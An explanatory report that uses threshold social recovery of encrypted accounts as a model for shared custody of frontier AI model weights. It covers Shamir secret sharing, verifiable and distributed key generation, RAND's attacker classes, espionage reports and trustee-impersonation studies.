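# Threshold social recovery as a model for shared custody of frontier AI model weights, and how compromised trustees undermine it

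## Two custody problems: a lost encrypted account and a frontier model's weights

Threshold social recovery lets the owner of an encrypted account regain access with the help of several people they trust. Each of these trustees holds one piece of the secret that unlocks the account, and a set number of them, the threshold, must agree before the owner gets back in. The same arrangement could in principle protect the key to the weights of a frontier AI model, meaning a model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. In this form of multi-party custody, the trustees would be companies, governments or other bodies, and none of them could decrypt, move or release the model alone.

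### Why the provider cannot restore the account

An ordinary online service stores customers' data in a form it can read, so a customer who forgets their password can prove who they are, by email or to a support desk, and regain access. End-to-end encryption removes this option. The user's devices encrypt the data before sending it, using a key that the provider never receives, and the provider's servers store only the encrypted version. The provider could still reset the user's password, but without the key the files would remain unreadable.

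Apple offers this kind of protection as an optional setting for most iCloud data. According to Apple's *How to turn on Advanced Data Protection for iCloud*, the company then lacks the keys needed to help users recover their data. Before turning the setting on, users must therefore set up either a recovery contact, who is a friend or relative, or a 28-character recovery key. If they later turn it off, their device uploads the encryption keys to Apple's servers and the company can help again.

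A person who loses every device and forgets the password loses the data for good, unless they prepared for it. Some users do not realize this, according to *SoK* (Blessing, Anderson and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how people log in to encrypted services and recover their accounts. Users of one encrypted email service said they could turn to the provider after losing a recovery code. A code on paper works as long as the paper survives, and people throw such papers out. Blessing and colleagues regard help from trusted contacts as the only dependable way to recover from losing all devices and all passwords at once. They also warn that, with every method, making an account easier for its owner to recover makes it easier for an attacker to take.

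### Five friends, any three of whom suffice

Suppose Ruth keeps twenty years of family photographs in an encrypted account. She picks five trustees: her brother, a neighbor, a colleague and two friends from university. Her phone splits the decryption key, the short secret that unlocks the account, into five shares and sends one to each trustee. She sets the threshold at three.

Two years later a burst pipe ruins her phone and laptop, and she has forgotten the password. She buys a new phone and asks for help. Her brother recognizes her voice and sends his share. The neighbor hears the story at the front door and does the same. The colleague has moved abroad and doesn't answer, and one of the friends has thrown away the device that held her share. The other friend distrusts the unfamiliar number, so she asks Ruth what went wrong at a certain birthday dinner. The answer satisfies her, and she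 sends the third share. The new phone can now reconstruct the key and open the photographs.

Ruth could still recover her account even though two of her five trustees failed her. The threshold also protected her from trustees who might snoop. Her brother's share revealed nothing by itself, so he would have needed two accomplices to read her data. Blessing and colleagues give the example of a relative who asks for access to recover family photos and then discovers years of messages in the same account. If that relative is the sole recovery contact, nobody else has to agree, a problem that a threshold partly fixes.

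Blessing and colleagues trace vouching by trusted contacts to a 2006 proposal from the security company RSA, and the threshold version to 2009. They found social recovery in use at an encrypted email and storage service and in a cryptocurrency wallet. Every version involves splitting the key, checking that the request is genuine, approving it, and using the result.

### What a model's weights are, and why theft is final

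A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well. Anyone with a full copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) puts the files of frontier models in the terabytes. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model for anyone to download in July 2026. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026) gives the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit connection could carry it out of a building in about three and a half hours. RAND's researchers think this size helps the defender, since a transfer that large is easier to spot or block than a short document, but this depends on someone monitoring the connection.

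The custody problem concerns only weights that a developer keeps closed. Once a developer has published a model's weights, as with Kimi K3, securing any particular copy is pointless.

Neither stolen photographs nor stolen weights can be recalled, but stolen weights also give the thief a working model. The thief avoids the cost of training, for which RAND cites reported figures of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running the model takes hardware, which RAND priced in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and a description of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND sequel, that a stolen weight file confers "immediate, deployable capability", meaning the thief can run the model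 and train it further without doing any research. The developer cannot switch that copy off or see what it is doing.

RAND's 2024 study counted one certain leak of a then-leading model and a second that is open to argument, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. A stolen model falls behind newer ones, but it can still do any harm it could do on the day of the theft.

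### The trouble with a single holder

If one company, or one person inside it, can decrypt the weights alone, an attacker has to defeat only that company or person. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Many involve no hacking, including bribery, extortion, getting an accomplice hired, and armed break-in.

Besides the risk of theft, a holder with sole control of a frontier model can misuse it. RAND studied theft, copying and mimicry, so the argument about misuse by the holder is this reference's own. An executive could run the model with its safeguards removed, against competitors or critics. An official who had gained control of it could use it against political opponents. Neither would need anyone's consent, and there might be no record that others could inspect.

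In account recovery, the trustees only have to decide whether the caller is Ruth, because she may do as she likes with her own photographs. A trustee for model weights could be certain that a request comes from the company's chief executive and still have good reason to refuse it.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

How secure a trustee needs to be depends on who might attack. The usual terms for describing attacks come from RAND's 2024 study, which sorted them into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions in 2026.

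| Class | Typical operation | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months; an insider has fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million |
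| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber-capable institution | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Each class has a matching security level. A system at SL1 can likely thwart OC1, and so on, though the standard is weaker near the top. RAND defines SL5 only as the level at which a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" operations of the highest class. The number of independent security layers still rises steeply, from two in RAND's sample system for SL3 to four for SL4 and eight for SL5. The SL5 system also keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use.

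In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for running models in heavy isolation and argues that builders could implement it today with proven technology. Its limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access suit it to national security work and pilot projects more than to a commercial service with millions of customers.

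Ruth's friends will probably never be targeted by even an OC1 attacker, but trustees for a frontier model should expect attackers of at least OC4. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Spreading the key among five trustees helps less than one might hope, because such a state could run a separate operation against each of them using less than 5% of its yearly capacity.

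The RAND study's analysis of state attackers mostly assumes a foreign country stealing in secret, and it warns that companies will find defending against them significantly harder where intelligence services have a history of operating on home soil. A government that can simply order a trustee to cooperate does not clearly belong to any of the five classes. The study's SL5 benchmark also includes an "irrecoverable key policy", which bars alternative access and key retrieval systems. On its face, that rules out social recovery, since Ruth's trustees are a second way in for when the first one fails. The two could be reconciled if a model's trustees were the only way in, with no master key. They would then take part in routine access as well as in emergencies, which is much more work than Ruth's friends took on.

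### AI companies as espionage targets

Reporting from late 2026 makes these attackers less hypothetical. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national who had worked there since July 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff had found a recorder, hidden in toilet paper, in a USB port behind the television of an executive conference room. The company concluded that it had been there for about two days. The engineer is charged with intercepting conversations or trying to. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that prosecutors also allege a Saudi military official bought the airline tickets on which the man's wife and infant son left the country. These remain allegations, and none concerns stolen weights.

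If they are true, the case spans RAND's classes, combining an insider's access (OC3) with possibly a state's resources. It also shows what an attacker can learn with a microphone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that research ideas can leak in a brief conversation, whereas a terabyte of weights cannot. That difference is somewhat less reassuring when a key is split among trustees, because a modern encryption key, or a share of one, is short enough to read aloud or photograph. The attacker would still have to get the encrypted file, but the file's size does not protect the key shares that the trustees hold.

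*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites five people familiar with the company, who say that internal warnings about security lapses began before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Most of the company's code sat in one shared repository, so anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain the model weights and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls. One source said that in August the executive in charge of the security effort moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure.

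The companies have also been hiring from US intelligence agencies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation that found OpenAI recruiting from the CIA, and Anthropic recruiting from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own staff. In its stock market filing, Anthropic warns of applicants with false identities, and of states or competitors putting pressure on employees after they join. The warning about pressure matters most for custody, because a company that held a share would rely on particular employees to protect it, and they could be pressured through their families, debts or nationality.

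### The question

Ruth got her photographs back because her trustees knew her, nobody was spending money to corrupt or deceive them, and she was entitled to what she asked for. All three conditions are in doubt for a frontier model's weights. The question is which protections of account recovery still work when the secret is those weights and attackers have reason to target the trustees.

Published work covers the two problems separately. The material on encrypted services and social recovery comes from Apple and from Blessing and colleagues, and the material on weights, attackers and security levels comes from RAND. The comparison, and the conclusions about what trustees of a model would have to do differently from Ruth's friends, are this report's own analysis.

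## Splitting a key so that any t of n trustees can restore it

Ruth's phone split her key into five shares, any three of which could restore it. The usual method comes from the cryptographer Adi Shamir, whose *How to Share a Secret* (1979) starts from a textbook puzzle about locks. Eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For every possible group of five, there must be a lock that the group cannot open, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist carries 252 keys. Ruth's five trustees, with a threshold of three, would need only ten locks and six keys each, but the numbers rise quickly as the group grows. In Shamir's scheme, each trustee holds a single number, however large the group.

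### Shares as points on a curve

Two points fix a straight line and three points fix a parabola. In general, t points fix a polynomial of degree at most t − 1. To share a secret with threshold t, a dealer (here, Ruth's phone) writes down a polynomial of that degree:

f(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹

The dealer sets the first coefficient, a₀, to the secret and picks the others at random. Trustee 1 gets f(1), trustee 2 gets f(2), and so on. No trustee gets f(0), which equals the secret.

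The dealer works modulo a prime p larger than both the secret and the number of trustees, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p, so every value lies between 0 and p − 1. These remainders form a finite field, in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division all work as usual. Ordinary whole numbers would leak information about the secret. For example, if the coefficients were positive and trustee 1 held 19, the secret would have to be less than 19.

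With p = 17, a secret of 11 and a threshold of three out of five, the dealer might draw 3 and 5 as the random coefficients, so f(x) = 11 + 3x + 5x². The first trustee's share is f(1) = 19, which is 2 modulo 17. Calculated the same way for x = 1 to 5, the five shares are 2, 3, 14, 1 and 15.

Now trustees 1, 3 and 5 want to restore the secret. They could solve for the whole parabola, but they only need its value at 0. Lagrange interpolation gives this directly, as a weighted sum of their shares. The coefficient for trustee i is the product of j / (j − i) over each of the other participating trustees j. For trustee 1 that is 3/2 × 5/4, or 15/8. Dividing by 8 modulo 17 means multiplying by 15, because 8 × 15 = 120 is one more than a multiple of 17. The coefficient is therefore 15 × 15 = 225, which leaves 4. The same calculation gives 3 for trustee 3 and 11 for trustee 5, so the sum is

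(4 × 2) + (3 × 14) + (11 × 15) = 215

and 215 leaves 11 modulo 17. Trustees 2, 3 and 4 would use the coefficients 6, 9 and 3, and they would also get 11. The coefficients depend only on which trustees take part, so there is no need to keep them secret.

### Why two shares reveal nothing

Suppose an attacker holds t − 1 shares and guesses that the secret is s. The guess adds the point (0, s), and exactly one polynomial of degree at most t − 1 passes through the resulting t points. Each of the p possible secrets therefore matches exactly one polynomial that the dealer might have drawn. Since the dealer drew the coefficients uniformly at random, all of these polynomials were equally likely, so the shares give the attacker no reason to prefer one secret to another.

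In the example, an attacker with the shares of trustees 1 and 3 can work out that the secret is 16 + 11y modulo 17, where y is trustee 5's share. As y runs from 0 to 16, this expression takes each of those values exactly once, so even a faster computer would not help the attacker narrow down the secret. The proof depends on the dealer's randomness. If a programmer never allowed 0 as the coefficient of x², to guarantee a true parabola, this attacker could rule out 13 as the secret.

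Shamir recommended setting n = 2t − 1, which three out of five satisfies. If Ruth loses two shares and a thief copies two of the remaining three, she can still recover the key and the thief cannot. Any three of her trustees can also block a recovery by refusing to take part. Shamir regarded that power as useful in a group of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", a description that fits the likely trustees of a frontier model better than it fits Ruth's friends.

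### Splitting the key rather than the file

A share in this scheme is as large as the secret itself. If a developer split the 1.56-terabyte download of Kimi K3 directly, each of five trustees would have to store 1.56 terabytes, and a recovery would require transferring three of those shares. If the developer instead encrypts the weights with a 256-bit key, only the 32-byte key has to be split. The dealer must then either use a prime larger than 2²⁵⁶ or cut the key into short blocks and split each one separately.

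The encrypted file can stay whole, and the developer can keep copies in several places in case one is destroyed. The guarantee that no amount of computing helps an attacker still covers the shares but not the file, which is only as safe as the cipher. With a good cipher this is a small loss, since an attacker would have to search about 10⁷⁷ possible keys.

The extra copies also create a risk, because a thief can steal one today and open it after obtaining the key, even if that takes five years.

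### False shares and a dishonest dealer

The plain scheme assumes that every trustee submits the correct number. If trustee 5 hands in 10 instead of 15, the group calculates 7 instead of 11, and the file will not open. If trustee 5 sees that result, he can work out the true key, because he knows that his number was 5 too low and that his coefficient was 11. He adds 5 × 11 = 55, which is 4 modulo 17, to the 7 and gets 11, while the other two trustees still have the wrong key.

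Feldman (1987) noted in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* that a dealer can prevent this by authenticating each share, so that trustees cannot invent their own. He considered a faulty dealer the more basic problem. If the dealer had given trustee 5 the number 10 in the first place, trustees 1, 3 and 5 would restore 7, while trustees 2, 3 and 4 would restore 11. All five would believe their shares were good until they tried to restore the key.

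In a verifiable secret sharing scheme, each trustee can test a share on arrival. Feldman's method relies on a calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse. The powers of 8 modulo 103 make a small example, because they repeat after every 17 steps, so that exponents behave like numbers modulo 17. The dealer raises 8 to each of the three coefficients (11, 3 and 5) and publishes the results, which are 23, 100 and 14. Trustee 3 holds the share 14 and calculates 8¹⁴, which leaves 34. Then she combines the published numbers in the way that the polynomial combines the coefficients at x = 3:

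23 × 100³ × 14⁹ = 34 (modulo 103)

The two results match, so her share lies on the curve the dealer published. A false share of 13 would have given 30. The trustees can run the same test at recovery on shares that others hand in, which exposes trustee 5's trick.

All of this works only if every trustee sees the same published numbers. In Chen and Lindell's *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority*, the trustees send each other the numbers they received, and any trustee who finds a mismatch stops. The protocol remains secure even if all but one of the trustees needed for a recovery are corrupt, though corrupt trustees can force it to halt. If a trustee is offline, such as a backup holder whose share sits in a vault, the dealer encrypts that share in a form that the online trustees can check without reading it.

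The published numbers do reveal some information. In the example, anyone can try the 17 exponents and find that 8¹¹ gives 23. With numbers of realistic size, no ordinary computer can do this, but a large quantum computer could. A 256-bit key for AES, the standard cipher for files, should withstand quantum attack. But publishing commitments to it on an elliptic curve (the usual modern setting for Feldman's method) removes that protection, as Brandão and Peralta (2026) warn in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, a document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

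A variant that Torben Pedersen published in 1991 avoids the leak. The dealer draws a second random polynomial and mixes its coefficients into the published numbers, which then fit every possible secret equally well. A quantum computer could help a dishonest dealer pass off bad shares, but it could not extract the key from the published numbers. A thief may store encrypted weights for years, so Pedersen's variant looks like the better choice for splitting a file key directly.

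### Generating a key that nobody has seen

A dealer who hands out valid shares still has the whole key. That is fine when the dealer is Ruth's phone, which has to have her key anyway. But if the key protects a model's weights, a dealer inside one company could use it without the trustees, which would defeat the purpose of having them.

In distributed key generation, the trustees create the key together, without a dealer. Each participating trustee picks a random number and splits it among all the trustees, and each trustee adds up the shares they receive. Suppose three trustees pick 4, 9 and 15. These add up to 28, so the key is 11 modulo 17, though nobody ever calculates it. Adding polynomials also adds their values at 0, so each trustee's total is a valid share of 11.

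If the trustees use Feldman's method to check the contributions, they also get a public key. The key is the product of the published values 8⁴, 8⁹ and 8¹⁵, which is 23 modulo 103, and anyone can use it to encrypt something that only a threshold of trustees can open. Chen and Lindell point out that a trustee who waits to see the others' published values can choose a contribution that skews the result. In their protocol, everyone therefore commits to a contribution before anyone reveals one.

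Distributed key generation suits a cryptocurrency wallet better than a model. A wallet's owner can create its key in pieces from the start, so there is never a complete copy to steal, but a model's weights start out unencrypted on the developer's machines. The trustees can be certain that none of them knows the key, but they still have to trust the developer, or inspect its data centers, to be sure that no unencrypted copy survives.

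### Shares stolen over several years

A thief who steals one share a year from Ruth's trustees has her key after three years. Proactive refresh defends against this. Shamir noted in 1979 that a dealer can choose a new polynomial with the same secret, so that shares from different "editions" cannot be combined. The version Chen and Lindell describe needs no dealer. A threshold of trustees each use a random polynomial to split the number 0 into shares, and every trustee adds the shares they receive to their old one.

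Suppose those polynomials add up to 3x + x². The refresh then looks like this, modulo 17:

| Trustee | Old share | Added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| 4 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 5 | 15 | 6 | 4 |

The new shares lie on 11 + 6x + 6x², which still equals 11 at x = 0. A thief with the old shares of trustees 1 and 3 and the new share of trustee 5 would calculate 9 instead of 11.

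Trustees can also remove someone by refreshing the shares without giving that person a new one, since the old share won't work with the refreshed ones. Shamir's own method instead relies on the departing trustee to destroy the share, which a dismissed executive or a hostile government may not do. To add a trustee, a threshold of the existing ones jointly calculate a new point on the curve without revealing it to each other. A complete handover to new trustees needs more checking. Wong and Wing (2001) showed in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution* that the new holders may end up with bad shares even if the old holders prove that they passed on pieces of valid ones.

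Refreshing the shares does not change the key, so it doesn't help once someone has taken the key itself or t shares issued in the same round. Trustees must also erase every copy of their old shares, because t forgotten backups from the same round will still restore the key. If the trustees suspect that the key has leaked, they need to generate a new one, re-encrypt the weights and destroy every copy of the old encrypted file. Even this won't protect the weights if the thief already has a copy of that file.

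Refresh also helps only against an attacker who works slowly. Monthly refresh forces a thief to take three shares within one month, which is hard for a criminal who succeeds only once a year. It does much less against a state that can attack all five trustees at once, as RAND's figures suggest the leading states can, and wait until it has access to all of them before taking the shares. The likelihood of such a combined theft depends on how independent the trustees are from each other.

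### Trustees of unequal standing

In the plain scheme, all trustees have equal say. Shamir suggested a simple way to give some people more say: give them more points on the curve. In his example, a company needs three points to sign a check. The president holds three, each vice-president two, and each other executive one, so the president can sign alone and a vice-president needs any one colleague.

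Weights like these cannot express every sensible rule. Suppose three companies and three governments hold the key to a model, and a release should require at least two of each. A plain threshold of four out of six comes close, but it would let three companies act with a single government. No choice of weights enforces the rule exactly. If the companies are A, B and C and the governments are X, Y and Z, the rule should accept {A, B, X, Y} and {A, C, X, Z} but reject {A, B, C, X} and {A, X, Y, Z}. The two accepted groups together contain the same members as the two rejected groups, each counted as often as it appears, so the two pairs have the same total weight. The accepted groups therefore cannot both reach the threshold while the rejected groups both fall short of it.

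The solution is to share the key in two layers. The dealer picks two random numbers that add up to the key, then splits the first among the three companies and the second among the three governments, so that any two members of each side can restore their number. A plain threshold would accept all 15 possible groups of four trustees, but this scheme accepts only the nine with two members from each side. Chen and Lindell note that their protocols, including refresh, work for any such tree of "and", "or" and threshold conditions. The parties to a custody agreement therefore face few mathematical limits on the rule they could choose. The stricter rule reduces availability, because any two governments can now block a release, whereas blocking one under the plain threshold takes three trustees.

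### Assembling the key, threshold decryption and multisignature

Once enough trustees have agreed, they can act on their agreement in several ways, which differ in where a complete key exists.

| | Assembling the key | Threshold decryption | Multisignature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trustee holds | A share of the key | A share of a private key | A whole key of their own |
| Each trustee sends | The share | A result calculated with the share | A signature on the request |
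| A complete decryption key exists | On the recovering device, at each release | For the released file only, on the receiving device | In the device that checks the signatures, all the time |

Just as Ruth's new phone assembled her key, Shamir's check-signing machine rebuilds the company's signature key from three cards, signs, and destroys the copy. Shamir argued that the machine needs no protection against inspection because it contains no secrets, but that is true only between uses. If someone has tampered with the machine, it can keep a copy of the key during a use, and whoever obtains that copy can sign without the trustees.

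Threshold decryption avoids this. Each trustee calculates something with a share and sends only the result. The private key from the earlier example, 11, has the public key 23. A developer who wants to lock up the key to one file picks a random number, say 12, and calculates 23¹² = 30 modulo 103. The number 30 serves as a mask for the file key. Next to the masked key the developer stores 8¹² = 81, and then forgets both the 12 and the 30. To open the file, trustees 1, 3 and 5 each raise 81 to the power of their share, which gives 72, 66 and 93. The recipient combines these with the same coefficients as before, this time as exponents:

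72⁴ × 66³ × 93¹¹ = 30 (modulo 103)

This restores the mask, and nobody has calculated 11.

*Kintsugi* (Ma and Kleppmann, 2025) uses a similar calculation for account recovery. A user who has lost a device contacts several recovery nodes, which may be servers or friends' devices. Each node applies its share to a disguised version of the user's password and returns the result. Once the user's new device has enough results, it derives the key to a backup. No node learns the password, and nobody rebuilds the shared secret. A threshold of colluding nodes would still have to guess the password. The design assumes that nodes may collude and try to learn what they can, but otherwise follow the protocol. This is too optimistic an assumption for the trustees of a frontier model. However, a scheme for model weights could also require a secret from the requester, so that a group of corrupt trustees could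 not open the weights without the developer.

For a model, threshold decryption protects the long-term private key, so releasing one version of the weights does not expose the others. It does not protect the released version, because the receiving machine gets that file's key and soon afterwards the weights. In theory, the trustees could use a threshold version of AES to decrypt the file jointly without ever producing a file key. But AES works in blocks of 16 bytes, and a file the size of Kimi K3 has about 98 billion of them. Brandão and Peralta ask developers of threshold AES to time at least one block, and give 256 operations as an example of a longer test. Even with threshold AES, the recipient would end up with decrypted weights.

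In a multisignature arrangement, each trustee signs the request with a personal key instead of holding a share of a single key, and a device releases the weights after counting enough valid signatures. This is easy to run, and unlike secret sharing, it leaves a lasting record of who approved what. But signatures cannot decrypt the weights, so the device has to hold the decryption key the whole time, and an attacker who breaks into it needs no signatures. Multisignature works well for cryptocurrency because the network rejects payments without enough signatures, whereas a stolen weights file runs on any suitable hardware. For weights, it makes more sense as a supplement to secret sharing, with trustees signing their approval as well as contributing a share.

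Threshold signatures are a different technique, despite the similar name. The trustees hold shares of one signing key and jointly produce one ordinary-looking signature, which need not show who took part.

### NIST's threshold programme in 2026

Shamir's scheme is simple enough to implement from a textbook, but the protocols that calculate with shares are not. Builders usually look to NIST for guidance, since much of the world's cryptography follows its standards, but NIST has no standard for these protocols yet. Its project page, *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography*, updated in November 2026, describes the project's main publications so far as internal reports.

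The most important of these is Brandão and Peralta's call for submissions, which NIST published in January 2026. It invites teams to submit complete specifications with open-source code for operations including joint signing, decryption and key generation. Brandão (2026), in *MPTS 2026 and the NIST Threshold Call*, told a NIST workshop that the process is "not a competition for selection of a standard". NIST wants to collect reference material, have experts examine it in public, and then decide what to recommend. In January, NIST planned to receive complete packages by October 19 and publish a first report in about 2027.

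That timetable has slipped. Teams first had to present their plans, which according to NIST they did in three rounds, with 26, 10 and 24 written proposals. The last talks took place on October 13, 2026. NIST had said it would confirm the deadlines for full packages only after that round, and its page still gave no dates in November.

Signatures dominate the list. Only two of the 60 proposals fall into the category for joint decryption with NIST's own public-key schemes, and only two teams propose a threshold version of AES. Custody of weights depends mainly on decryption and key generation, so the work it most needs is among the less developed. NIST also plans to disallow its current quantum-vulnerable signature and public-key encryption standards by 2035, and the masking method in the example above is vulnerable to quantum attack too. Several teams propose replacements that should resist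 such attacks, but these are newer and more complex.

The call also requires weaker evidence of security against one kind of attacker. Teams must prove that their scheme withstands trustees who break the rules. But for an attacker who watches the protocol and then decides whom to corrupt, Brandão and Peralta ask only for a reasoned technical argument, because proofs are so difficult. A state that wants a model's weights would choose its targets this way, after learning which trustees are weakest. At NIST's *MPTS 2026* workshop, the cryptographer Elizabeth Crites presented a plausible attack of this type on a wide range of threshold signature schemes, including one in real-world use. Nobody can prove these schemes fully secure against such an attacker without modifying them or assuming that a newly defined mathematical problem is hard. A group that set up custody in 2026 could rely on Shamir's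 proof for stored shares, but it would have to commission its own review of any protocol that calculates with them.

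## How trustees check who is asking

In Shamir's scheme, any three shares restore the key, whether Ruth or a thief collects them, so her photographs are safe only if her trustees send their shares to her and nobody else. Social verification is how they make sure of that.

### One recovery from start to finish

Suppose a thief called Carl tries to recover Ruth's account. Services differ in the details, but most use some version of the following steps.

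Carl begins by entering Ruth's account name on a new phone, which is easy because account names are rarely secret. He then has to find out who her trustees are. Some services also require a PIN or access to the owner's cloud storage.

Next, the service may notify the trustees and alert Ruth through her devices and email. A trustee who wasn't expecting the notice can call her. If Ruth still has her phone, she learns that someone is pretending to be her.

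Carl must then get past the personal check. Ruth's brother should speak to her face to face or by phone, ideally by calling a number he already has. He can tell very little about who wrote a text message or an email.

If Carl fools the brother, the share still has to reach Carl's phone. Apple's *Account recovery contact security* describes one way to tie this delivery to the personal check. The trustee's device generates a short code, and the trustee reads it out to the person asking. That person types it into the new device, and the two devices use it to set up an encrypted connection. The secret goes only to a device on which someone has entered the code. With a threshold of three, Carl needs to repeat the trick twice more before anyone warns Ruth.

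Even then he may have to wait several days, during which the service keeps notifying Ruth and she can cancel the recovery. If she doesn't, his phone restores the key and he gets access.

A service can limit the damage afterwards by replacing the key. PreVeil (2026), a company that sells encrypted email and file storage to businesses, does this after every recovery so that nobody can repeat it without the trustees' consent. If Ruth later recovered her account from Carl, the new key would prevent him from accessing anything she added, but he would still have whatever he had downloaded.

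### From one colleague to three of four friends

*Fourth-Factor Authentication* (Brainard, Juels and colleagues, 2006) proposed adding "somebody you know" to the three usual ways of proving identity: something you know, something you have and something you are. The proposal was meant for offices where employees logged in with a PIN and a key-fob number that changed every minute. Employees who had left the fob at home called a help desk. Vendors estimated that each call cost $15 to $30, and the staff who answered often didn't know the caller.

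In the prototype from the security company RSA, a colleague registered as a helper checks the employee's identity. She contacts him by phone or in person. Once he recognizes her, he logs in with his own fob and PIN, receives a temporary code, and reads it to her. She has a few minutes to enter the code with her own PIN, and then chooses a password that lasts a day or two. The server logs the event and notifies them both.

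One helper is enough to vouch for a colleague, so only her PIN prevents a dishonest helper from requesting a code and logging in as her. Brainard and colleagues noticed that he could capture the PIN by letting her log in on his computer. They also worried that if the process were convenient enough to use every week, people would start vouching for each other without thinking.

Schechter, Egelman and Reeder (2009), in *It's Not What You Know, But Who You Know*, adapted the idea for Microsoft's Hotmail, whose users had no company administrator to turn to as a last resort. They dropped the PIN and required more people. Each account holder named four trustees and needed codes from three.

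A trustee went to Microsoft's recovery website, entered her own email address and the account holder's, and received a personal link by email. The website asked why she wanted a code. It listed the most suspicious answers first and displayed a warning if she chose one of them. Before seeing the six-character code, she had to type her name under a pledge confirming her answer and that she understood the risks. Once one trustee had a code, the system emailed the others and encouraged them to call the account holder.

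### What the 2009 experiments found

Schechter and colleagues ran three experiments on a website that looked like a working Microsoft service. The trustees didn't know they were in a study.

The first experiment tested whether real owners could get back into their accounts. The researchers invited 43 Hotmail users who had named their trustees several months earlier. Thirty opened the instructions, and 19 made a real effort to reach their trustees. Seventeen of the 19 collected three codes, 12 of them within a day. The paper's 89% success rate leaves out everyone who gave up early. Among all 30 who opened the instructions, the rate was 57%, though people locked out of their own accounts would presumably try harder than study volunteers.

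One of the two who failed had entered invalid email addresses for her trustees. The other had asked for the codes by text message, and two of her trustees refused because the website had told them to reject such requests to keep out impostors.

Few participants remembered whom they had chosen. Of the 18 who obtained at least two codes, 13 had to look up their trustees, even though doing so carried a two-hour penalty in a contest with prizes for the fastest. A service therefore has to give some reminder to a person who has not yet proved their identity and may be an attacker.

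The second experiment tested forged emails. Fifteen participants opened new email accounts in their own names, as an impostor might, and wrote to people they would have picked as trustees. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, helped write the messages. Of the 89 trustees with recorded outcomes, four sent back a code or the means to get one, 52 contacted the participant through a genuine channel, and 33 apparently did nothing.

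From these figures, Schechter and colleagues estimated an attacker's chances against a full set of four trustees. Let c be the probability that a trustee gives up a code (4/89) and d the probability that a trustee ignores the message (33/89). The attacker needs three codes before anyone alerts the owner. He succeeds if the first three trustees all comply, or if one of the first three ignores him and the other three comply:

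c³ + 3dc³ = c³(1 + 3d) ≈ 0.019%

That is about one attempt in 5,200. If two codes were enough, his chances would be just under half a percent. These numbers are rough because the formula assumes that trustees are independent of each other and that a single warning stops the attack.

Later work often uses a success rate of about 5% per trustee for this kind of impersonation. *On the Security of Trustee-based Social Authentications* (Gong and Wang, 2014) uses that figure to model attacks that spread from account to account through shared trustees. The figure comes from the same four of the 89 trustees in the 2009 study, so its reuse isn't independent confirmation.

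Phone calls from someone close to the owner worked far better. In the third experiment, nine pairs of people, mostly spouses or old friends, took turns calling each other's trustees and trying to get a code from them. They succeeded in 19 of 42 calls, or 45%. In the 23 failed calls, the callers reported that five trustees were unwilling to help, 14 were unable to provide the code, and four were too confused by the request, so suspicion explained few of the failures. Callers who already knew the trustee succeeded in 14 of 25 calls, compared with 5 of 17 for the rest, but the sample was too small to establish a difference.

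If each trustee had a 45% chance of giving a caller their code, the caller would collect at least three of four codes about a quarter of the time, assuming the trustees acted independently and none of them warned the owner. The researchers deliberately chose conditions that favored the attacker, and they thought telling trustees about their role in advance would help. Apple, Google and Bitkey now require trustees to accept an invitation. However, a caller can now clone the owner's voice, which a stranger could not do in 2009.

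### Codes that a provider checks, and keys that trustees really share

In the Hotmail study, Microsoft's server issued and checked the codes, which contained no part of any key. The threshold was a rule in Microsoft's software, so the company could have changed it or reset the password without the codes. Blessing and colleagues compare this system to Shamir's and describe Facebook's later version as secret sharing, but these systems resemble Shamir's only in requiring a minimum number of trustees to take part. When trustees hold shares of a key that the provider lacks, the provider cannot waive the threshold, even if an employee wants to or a court orders it.

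| Service | Trustees needed | What a trustee contributes | Can the provider restore access alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Trusted Contacts (withdrawn) | Three, out of three to five | A code that Facebook checks | Yes |
| Google | One, out of up to ten | A choice of number that Google checks | Yes |
| Apple | One, out of up to five | One part of a two-part secret | Not for end-to-end encrypted data |
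| PreVeil | From two to all but one | A share of the key | No |
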